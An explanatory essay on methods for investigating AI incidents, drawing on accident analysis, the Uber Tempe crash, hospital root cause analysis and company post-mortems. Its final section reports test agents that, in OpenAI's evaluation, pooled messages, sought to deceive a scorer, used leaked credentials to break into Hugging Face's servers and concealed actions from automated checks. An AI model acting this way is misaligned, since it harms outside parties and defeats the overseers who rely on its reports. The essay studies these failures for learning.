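1. **Assemble the basic facts.** The loss is the customer table. The dangerous state was that a command to delete live data could take effect without anyone confirming the target. The safety constraint is that this must not happen. The reviewers list the events without judging them and write down the questions they raise, such as why the agent didn't check which copy it was using.
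2. **Draw the control structure.** Managers set rules for the engineers, the engineers set the agent's permissions, an employee gives the agent its task, and the agent sends commands to the database. For each relation, the reviewers also draw the feedback that should have come back.
3. **Examine each controller.** The agent's process model was wrong because the scaffold had removed the label from its feedback. The employee thought that the agent could reach only test data. The engineers had given it broad credentials for an earlier job, and nothing reminded them to withdraw these.
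4. **Examine the structure as a whole.** The engineers relied on the employee to watch the agent, while the employee relied on the engineers' permissions to limit it. This gap is easy to miss when examining one controller at a time. The reviewers also ask what had changed. For example, months without an accident may have led managers to give the agent more work.
5. **Recommend improvements.** The engineers could make the database return its name with every result, and withdraw credentials automatically when a job ends. Hospital reviewers also rank such remedies by their strength.

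An event-based review would report that the label went missing at step 14, while a CAST review would report that the database's feedback did not reliably show the agent which copy it was using. The CAST finding also covers the runs in which the agent guessed correctly and nobody noticed a problem.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls the search for one root cause a seduction because it creates an illusion of control. Investigators who look for one cause usually settle on an operator's error or a technical fault, and the same accident happens again. CAST can instead produce too many causes, because almost every control relation in a large organisation has some defect and the method doesn't measure how much each one contributed. A reviewer of an AI incident could measure this by rerunning the incident with one relation repaired at a time and counting the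 deletions in each set of reruns.

### Do the methods and the analysts agree?

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter applied three methods, AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP, to a 2008 flood in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge that killed six students and their teacher on an outdoor trip. The three analyses differed considerably. The researchers recommended AcciMap with an added list of categories for contributing factors, because an AcciMap shows how causes are connected in one accident, and shared categories let investigators compare several accidents.

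Underwood and Waterson (2014) compared three methods of accident analysis by applying them to the 2007 derailment of a passenger train at Grayrigg in England. The methods were AcciMap, STAMP and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's method, which builds on Reason's Swiss cheese model. They found that all three could be used to analyse the railway as a system, and that the Swiss cheese model remained usable despite its critics' claim that it is too simple. STAMP reflected systems theory most clearly, but the other two gave a more concise account of the findings.

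Neither study could show which method was most accurate, because nobody has an independent list of the true causes of a flood or a derailment. Researchers could test the methods' accuracy with AI agents by planting known faults in a system and giving the records to reviewers who use different methods.

Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, suggest choosing a method based on how tightly the system's parts depend on one another and how well people can describe how it works. By this reasoning, a simple chain of causes may be enough for a single agent that follows a fixed script, but hundreds of agents that exchange messages need a method that can represent their interactions.

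Researchers have also tested whether different analysts using HFACS give the same answer. Li and Harris (2006) applied it to 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Agreement between coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 depending on the category. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military version at an air traffic control unit and found low agreement in all three of their field studies, both between different people and when the same people coded the same reports again months later.

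A review of 14 papers by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) was more favourable. Most of the papers reported acceptable agreement between coders, which tended to be higher when the coders had more training and used the original HFACS categories. Two of the three reviewers had created HFACS, so independent confirmation matters.

Even when reviewers in such studies agree on how to classify causes, they might not find the same causes in the evidence. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) found HFACS reliable when 125 safety professionals used it to sort 95 causal factors, but someone had already extracted these factors from accident reports. The study did not test whether the professionals would identify the same factors themselves. A trial of any scheme for AI incidents should start from the raw transcripts and logs.

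### Where investigators stop

In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), Rasmussen described the stop rules that investigators tend to follow. They stop tracing causes at one of three points:

- They run out of information.
- They reach something abnormal but familiar that seems a reasonable explanation.
- They reach something they know how to fix.

Where an investigation stops also depends on its purpose. An investigator who wants to assign responsibility will usually stop at a person who did something wrong and was in control of their actions, while one who wants to prevent a recurrence will stop at a cause that can be fixed.

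All three stopping points can distort a review of an AI agent. A reviewer without access to training records may stop at the transcript, and one who has often seen models invent facts may accept "the model hallucinated" as a full explanation. The third is probably the most tempting with AI, because a developer can add a sentence to the system prompt in minutes. The reviewer may then name the missing sentence as the cause and leave the permissions unexamined.

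An investigation manual can determine where an investigation stops before anyone has looked at the evidence. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. All eight used a model in which accidents result from chains of causes that can branch and combine, and they generally covered human, technical, organisational and informational factors. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their accident model. These causes then typically become the specific problems that people fix. According to an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, investigators rarely recognise such models explicitly, although their methods depend on them.

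Practical limits also affect how far investigators look. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 Swedish investigators from several fields. Many investigations stopped at preventable causes, meaning those that already had a practical remedy. This is sensible for an organisation that has to act soon. But if every investigation stops there, the reports will together contain few causes that nobody yet knows how to fix, even if those causes are common.

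A review team can reduce this risk by writing down its questions and stop rule before it reads the records. At the end, it should report why it stopped at each point, distinguishing cases where it found no earlier cause from cases where the developer refused to share the training data.

### The Tempe inquiry

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the software, the brakes, the operator, the company and the authorities.

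The software detected the pedestrian well before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Most of its classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassified her as "other", an unknown object, and predicted that she would stay still |
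| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It returned to "other", placed her partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, could no longer steer around her, and suppressed braking |
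| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Two design choices explain most of this. The software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also did not consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. A reviewer who looked for one decisive misclassification would choose too small a unit of analysis, because the rule that discarded her earlier positions made every reclassification dangerous.

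The braking design left little chance of recovery. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not to make the impact less severe.

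The one-second delay was not decisive by itself and has to be considered together with the limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, with about 22 metres to go. A rough calculation suggests that braking as hard as the software allowed from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, but the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept it at around 30 mph or more.

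Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

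In-car video showed that the operator spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards a mobile phone, which was streaming a television programme. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The company had made such inattention more likely and harder to detect. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience of safety management. Managers rarely watched the video from the cars, but they knew of the problem before the crash because they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

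Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car if a person was in it. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, asked developers for safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted a report, while California alone had approved 62 developers for testing.

### What the probable-cause statement selected

US investigators have to summarise each accident in a statement of probable cause. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed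 the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

The but-for test does not explain this order, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and so would the Volvo's own brakes in most of the simulations. The order does fit Hitchcock and Knobe's finding that people tend to pick out whatever departs from a norm, since the operator had broken an explicit rule and Uber had few safety rules. The statement includes Uber because the investigators compared the company with an outside standard, the safety management systems used in aviation.

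The recommendations point to different units. Two are addressed to NHTSA, which the statement of probable cause does not mention, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities, and one to Uber. None is about the operator. Someone who read only the statement would conclude that the main problem was a distracted person, rather than the lack of oversight that the recommendations suggest when read alone. An AI review that reduces its findings to one sentence is likely to create the same confusion.

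The explanation of the operator's behaviour is also weaker than the rest. The NTSB calls the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cites many studies of people who monitor machines. These studies support the general claim, but they can't establish that complacency is why this operator watched television, especially as the programme was streaming before the car reached a public road.

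The inquiry listed the causes it had ruled out, including the operator's training, fatigue, the car's mechanical condition and the emergency response. AI reviews could easily include a similar list, so that readers can tell whether the investigators considered a possible cause and rejected it or never looked into it.

### Comparing these inquiries with AI reviews

Aviation regulators specify what a flight recorder must record. US rules list around 90 measurements for modern airliners, such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. The records in the Tempe case were closer to those of an AI developer. Uber had chosen what to record for its own engineering work, and it gave the investigators the data, but they could check the car's movements against the Volvo's separate recording system. After an AI incident, investigators can check the developer's records against the affected company's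 logs, if those logs still exist.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argue that robots and other autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators can find out how and why one caused an accident. For an agent based on a language model, the closest equivalent of sensor data is the exact context at each step, and tool calls correspond to a robot's movements. Internal states are harder to record usefully. The chain of thought may omit what influenced an action, while the model's full internal activity would take up far more storage and be difficult to interpret.

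Investigators need the right to read what a recorder holds. Annex 13 gives that right to the investigating country, and the air law article *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* connects investigators' access to crucial evidence with their independence and with the rule against blame. In the United States, a federal law prevents people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's report as evidence, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department took part in the Tempe inquiry. Investigators of AI incidents mostly depend on what a developer agrees to share, and the developer has no such protection if someone later uses the investigators' report in court.

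Human witnesses can describe things no device recorded, but they can also be wrong or lie. The operator in Tempe told investigators that their personal phone had been in a purse and that they had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log recorded no interaction at that time, and the streaming service's records contradicted the account of the phone. More usefully, several operators said in interviews that they often met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so Uber should have expected this danger.

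An AI agent's later account of its own conduct needs at least as much checking, because it is new text and not a memory of the run. However, investigators can interview the employees who set up the agent, as they would interview Uber's managers. They should do so before the employees read the transcript, to limit hindsight bias.

Investigators of transport accidents usually have one crash and a limited number of similar machines to study. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, and its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The report does not give the number of those trips on which a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car, so readers can't tell how often the software failed in that situation. The developer of a popular AI model may have millions of transcripts to search for similar situations. But a fault in the model is present in every copy from the first day, so the developer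 has less time to find it before it causes harm elsewhere.

The biggest difference is that reviewers can run an AI model again. The Tempe investigators could not put the same operator through the same drive again, so they had to estimate what an attentive person would have done. Uber did partly rerun the machinery by simulating the crash with a September 2018 version of its software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

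This simulation is weak evidence about the cause by the standards for testing an AI agent. The NTSB doesn't report a run of the original software in the same simulator, so readers can't tell whether the simulator would have reproduced the crash. Uber had also changed several things at once, including how the software tracked objects and how it braked. The result suggests that the new version would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which change mattered. Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have performed worse.

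### Choosing incidents by what they can teach

Before choosing a unit of analysis, an organisation with many incidents has to choose which of them to investigate. Under its Serious Incident Framework, England's health service used to require hospitals to investigate every incident above a certain severity, normally within 60 working days. In 2022 NHS England introduced a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, and asked each organisation to concentrate on the incidents it could learn the most from.

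Each organisation studies its own records and publishes a plan for responding to different kinds of incident. A few kinds still require a full investigation, such as deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. For others, staff can choose a shorter review. If a hospital already understands why patients fall on a ward and is working on the problem, continuing that work may do more good than investigating another fall.

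In the energy industry, the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) similarly recommends that companies set clear priorities for which incidents to investigate, and include near misses.

This approach suits AI developers, whose searches can turn up far more misconduct than anyone has time to investigate. Severity alone would be a poor guide. In the AISI test, the maintainer refused the malicious code and it did little harm, but the attempt showed a lot about how far an agent would go. A developer could give priority to incidents with an unknown cause, complete records and a model that is still available for reruns. It should also favour incidents in set-ups that many other customers use.

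However, a developer that investigates only the incidents it expects to learn from could decide that it would learn nothing from the most embarrassing ones. Publishing the selection rules in advance makes this harder, as does a short list of incident types that the developer must always investigate, like the one in the English framework. People harmed by an incident may also want an explanation even if the developer has seen the same fault before.

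## Matching findings and remedies to the unit

Other people will act on reviewers' findings. A finding that claims more than the evidence supports can lead engineers to repair the wrong part of the system.

### Wording a finding

The table shows three common errors in the invented database case. In each, the reviewers examined one unit of analysis and drew a conclusion about another.

| Error | Unsound finding | Sound finding |
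|---|---|---|
| From one run to a disposition | "The model is careless with live data." | "In this run, the agent deleted a live table after guessing which copy it was using." |
| From a disposition to this run | "The agent deleted the table because this model tends to act on guesses." | "This model often acts on guesses in similar tasks. The transcript shows an unchecked guess at step 37, so the tendency probably contributed." |
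| From a missing safeguard to the origin of the behaviour | "The agent deleted the table because nobody had to confirm deletions." | "Nobody had to confirm deletions, so the command took effect at once. We do not know why the agent sent it." |

If reviewers wrongly blame the model's disposition, the model will turn out to behave well on similar tasks. By then, the company might have replaced the model but kept the scaffold that cut off the label, so the new model could make the same guess.

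A model's disposition may not explain what happened in a particular run, and checking the run's context can show this. Suppose the context contains a message from an employee saying that the agent is working on the staging copy. The agent then had a reason to believe that, and the model's habit of guessing may have played no part.

A missing safeguard can let harm through, but it doesn't explain why the agent attempted the action. When reviewers treat it as the cause, the conduct continues after the repair. For example, a company adds a confirmation step for deletions, and a month later the agent overwrites a live table with an update command, which needs no confirmation. Similarly, an engineer may fix the system prompt of one product and then see the same conduct in another product that uses the same model.

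A finding is easier to check if it includes the comparison and the numbers, as in "With the label restored and nothing else changed, the agent deleted the table in 2 of 100 reruns instead of 24." The verb also matters, since "allowed" suits a permission and "made more likely" suits something that changed a rate.

### Training changes at OpenAI

Companies sometimes publish a report on a failure, which the software industry calls a post-mortem. In three post-mortems from 2025, companies attributed one failure to training, another to the system prompt and the third to the servers.

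On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

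By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A successful repair does not show where the cause was, because a prompt can hold back a tendency that came from training. If the new prompt had stopped the flattery completely, a reviewer might have blamed the old prompt even if the cause was in training.

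Restoring the earlier version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the cause was in the update but does not show which part was responsible. OpenAI had changed how it used feedback, memory and newer data. One change was a new reward signal (a score that training uses to make some answers more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and does not report retraining the model with any one change left out. The evidence therefore supports no finding stronger than that the update made the model more flattering and the new signal may have contributed.

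OpenAI's findings about its decision to release the update are better supported. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. Its remedies mostly concern this decision. It promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a release over bad behaviour even if the other measures look good. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and system prompts.

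### Instructions in Grok's prompt

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. The next day, Elon Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk was attributing the posts to the model's disposition and to the users who took advantage of it.

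xAI's own statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, blames the software that prepares Grok's input. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update began adding a set of old instructions. It stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X. xAI's engineers ran ablations on the instructions and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human, which led it to echo hate speech already in the thread. xAI deleted the added instructions, then simulated the threads that had triggered the replies to check that the problem was gone.

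This is better evidence of a specific cause than OpenAI had, because xAI changed the suspected lines and observed the effect, although it published no rates. But its claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is too strong, because the ablations show only that the lines affected this model, not that a different model would have followed them. xAI also points out that its other services built on Grok models were unaffected. Those services didn't receive the added instructions, but they probably didn't receive the same hateful threads either, so their good behaviour doesn't rule out the model as a contributing cause.

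The July incident also shows the limits of an earlier repair. In May, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints its three remedies: publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two of these suited a finding about one person's edit, but in July the unwanted instructions came from a software update. If xAI had concluded in May that nothing checked the complete text reaching the model, it might have added a check that would have caught both changes. xAI did not say whether anyone reviewed the July update, so outsiders can't tell whether the new review failed or did not apply.

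In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). When similar conduct recurs after a prompt has been repaired, reviewers have reason to examine the model's disposition. The recurrence doesn't prove that the disposition is the cause, since both the model and the prompt may have changed in the meantime.

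### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and didn't begin investigating until late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Known extent |
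|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Servers sometimes gave a high probability to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler error | Late August | A fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, and suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

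The best evidence that the servers were at fault comes from comparing the same models on different machines. Neither the corrupted output nor the compiler error affected Claude on other companies' platforms. Engineers also wrote a short program that reproduced the compiler error on the specialised chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, and the post-mortem says only that the error could have affected that model.

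The measured extent of the routing fault depends on whether reviewers count requests or users. At most 16% of requests in any hour went to the wrong servers, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Reviewers should count requests for findings about the servers and users for findings about who was affected.

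The compiler error also shows how a remedy can hide a cause. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. The following August, they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, corrected it, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second fault that it had hidden for months.

Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes, and replaced the fast method with an exact one. It also promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on live systems. Its existing tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

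### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

A post-mortem from the following spring, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, is equally detailed. Users again complained of a general decline, and Anthropic traced it to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
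- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. This should have happened once, but an error repeated it at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

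Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API saw none of these faults, which is evidence that the scaffold caused them. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline.

Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it deliberately lowered the product's default reasoning level after its own tests had shown slightly worse results. The statement can be true of the model and still mislead the product's users. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that the problems had "specific technical causes", which fits the deletion error better than the deliberate change to the default.

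The server repairs of 2025 could not have prevented these faults. But in both years users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it, which suggests a weakness in how the organisation checks quality. Several of the 2026 remedies address this. More employees will use the same version as customers, and Anthropic will test every change to the system prompt on each model.

### What hospitals recommend after accidents

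Hospitals have a longer record of matching remedies to causes, and it is not encouraging. After a serious incident, most US hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, in which a team looks for contributing factors and proposes changes. Safety engineers rank such changes by strength. The strongest remove the hazard by design, the next strongest block it with a physical guard, and the weakest warn people about it.

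*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens during a cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a new protocol, training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon implanted the wrong lens in another patient. The investigators had identified the extra lens as a cause, but none of the measures the paper lists would have kept an extra lens out of the room.

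The table compares possible remedies in this case and the database case. Only the poster comes from the hospital's plan.

| Type of remedy | Wrong lens | Deleted table |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Bring only the chosen lens into the room | Give the agent a separate copy to work on, with no connection to live data |
| Guard against it | Keep the lens in a case that opens only for the matching patient's code | Give the agent read-only credentials for live data |
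| Warn | Put up a poster about double checks | Add a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to check |

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 root cause analyses from one large US teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. The hospital's teams proposed solutions in 106 of them. The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of an existing policy (15.2%). For example, after surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the counting policy was effective, blamed human error, and proposed reviewing the policy at staff meetings. Surgeons continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital analysed each case.

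The abstract gives a total of 731 solutions, but the main text gives 499. The lower figure fits the reported average of 4.7 solutions per analysis. The repeated incidents don't prove that the solutions failed, since nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without them.

Other hospitals seem to have similar problems. *Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, found that investigators attributed a high proportion of root causes to staff behaviour and that most of their recommendations were weak. Peerally and colleagues also cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of recommendations.

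The evidence for the hierarchy is limited. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* describes it as a ranking by presumed effectiveness, and Kellogg and colleagues say that no trials have tested the solutions from root cause analyses. The reasoning behind the hierarchy is still sound. According to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, which describes how England's health service trains its safety specialists, the stronger measures work without much human involvement. By that standard, a confirmation step for deletions is one of the weaker measures.

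### Retraining a model or limiting its permissions

Adding a sentence to the system prompt is like putting up a poster in a hospital, but it can have a much larger effect. The model receives the prompt every time it runs, and a few lines were enough to change Grok's behaviour. Engineers can also measure a sentence's effect by removing it, which hospitals rarely do with posters. However, the sentence works only to the extent that the model follows it.

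Retraining is also stronger than training hospital staff, because employees forget a course or leave, while every copy of a retrained model behaves in the new way. But retraining changes only how likely an action is. Suppose it reduces the share of runs in which the agent tries to delete the live table from 24% to 2%. In 10,000 similar runs, the company would still lose a table about 200 times. With read-only credentials and no retraining, the agent would try about 2,400 times, and the credentials would block every attempt. Using both would leave about 200 blocked attempts, few enough for someone to investigate each one.

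The two remedies also need different evidence. One run is enough to justify narrower credentials, because it shows what the old ones allowed. Justifying retraining takes evidence of a disposition across many tasks. After retraining, the developer also has to check that the new model hasn't become worse in other ways, as GPT-4o did. It therefore makes sense to limit permissions first and retrain later, keeping a copy of the old model for reruns.

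Limiting permissions does not always work. An agent that maintains live databases needs permission to delete tables, and a chatbot can flatter someone without any permissions. In such cases, the developer has to change the model or its instructions, or add a check on its output.

The choice of unit also depends on who will make the fix. Ezell and colleagues point out that different people can correct different kinds of causes. If an attacker's web page hijacks an agent, the agent's developers can improve how it filters incoming text, while others can block the page. The company in the database case can narrow the agent's credentials the same day, but only the developer can retrain the model.

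### Cause and responsibility

A finding that a model's disposition contributed to an incident does not determine who should be held responsible. Suppose the developer in the database case had warned customers that the model often acts on guesses, and the company had given it access to live data anyway. Most people would hold the company mainly responsible. If the developer had known about the tendency and kept quiet, most people would blame the developer instead, even though the causal finding would be the same.

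People can also contribute to a harm without being responsible for it. If OpenAI is right about the reward signal, ChatGPT's users helped cause the flattery by approving of it, but they were only rating answers. OpenAI accepted that interpreting the ratings correctly was its own job.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many organisations contribute. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. A hospital may have to answer for a badly designed device because it can't make the supplier redesign it. Similarly, Anthropic had to answer to its customers for errors caused partly by a compiler fault, although it needed the compiler's engineers to help fix it.

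Peerally and colleagues want hospitals to separate learning from blame, as aviation does, with clear rules on when investigators should refer a case to a court or regulator. A review of an AI incident can do the same by recording what each person knew and decided, without judging whether they broke a duty. xAI's account of the May incident omits most of this. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process but did not name the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what happened to those involved. Grok's reply blaming a "rogue employee" is not evidence that one was responsible.

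## A full case: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a routine test. OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models can break into software. In each task, the agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain secret data called a flag. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in an isolated environment without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

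The agents could install software from a shared package store called Artifactory, and some found that they could also leave messages there. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated the incident with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They traced the main message board to an agent that had decided its task was impossible and asked for help late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

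- By 9 July, agents had worked out how to calculate flags without using the specified weakness. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject these flags, so they began looking for ways to deceive it.
- On 10 July, an agent found exposed credentials of Hugging Face users on the internet and shared them on the board.
- On 11 July, the same agent managed to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents joined in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands there.
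- Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out those that remained.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

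### What each review examined

Hugging Face examined the steps of the intrusion into its systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira thought it was mapping what it could do, fairly cautiously. Fortune adds that the models may not even have considered this cheating.

The agents' reasoning contradicts that last suggestion. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the limits of their task, and one carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". An agent's caution on a server is evidence that it avoided damage, but not that it thought it had permission.

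OpenAI examined its own systems and controls, including how the agents reached the internet and the alerts its staff received. It also searched its training records for the origin of the agents' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

| Reviewer | Main unit of analysis | What this explains best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The steps of the intrusion | How the agents moved through its servers | Why they were there |
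| OpenAI | Its systems and controls | Why nothing stopped the agents | Why staff made the decisions they did |
| METR and Redwood Research | The group of agents | Why the agents attacked, and how they divided the work | Where the tendency came from |

The reviewers also disagree about the motive. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, while Greenblatt and the METR researchers emphasise learning about the scorer. The researchers had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Most showed both interests, with 97 interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30.

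The agents worried about a scorer that would check their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set one up, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. A reviewer with only Hugging Face's server logs could not have discovered the agents' mistake, because it appears only in their reasoning and in the settings of OpenAI's test.

### The questions METR and Redwood could answer

The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. The table gives their answers in brief.

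| Agreed question | Unit of analysis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing or intend them for release? | The deployed system | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%), which is on public release |
| What prompts and instructions did the agents have? | The deployed system | ExploitGym tasks that allowed only the specified weakness, and later requests from other agents |
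| What were the key actions, in order? | The actions | The sequence from the first message to the loss of access |
| How did the agents reason, and how did this change? | The run | Most knew that the attack was out of bounds but thought it would help the group |
| Did they take active steps to conceal their actions? | The action, read as part of its run | Often from automated checks, and rarely from people |
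| Did they collaborate significantly, and how? | The group of agents | Yes, on projects that a single agent could probably not have completed |
| Did the nature of the test contribute? | The deployed system | Yes, mainly through impossible tasks |

The answer on reasoning is less certain than the others because the investigators had a model check only 10 to 30 transcripts to find out whether agents knew they were doing something unintended.

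Six of the questions resemble ones in METR's proposal of July 2026. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on the nature of the test. It is a reasonable question, but it invites a finding about ExploitGym and not about the model. The agreement also left out three topics from METR's proposal:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
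- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it.

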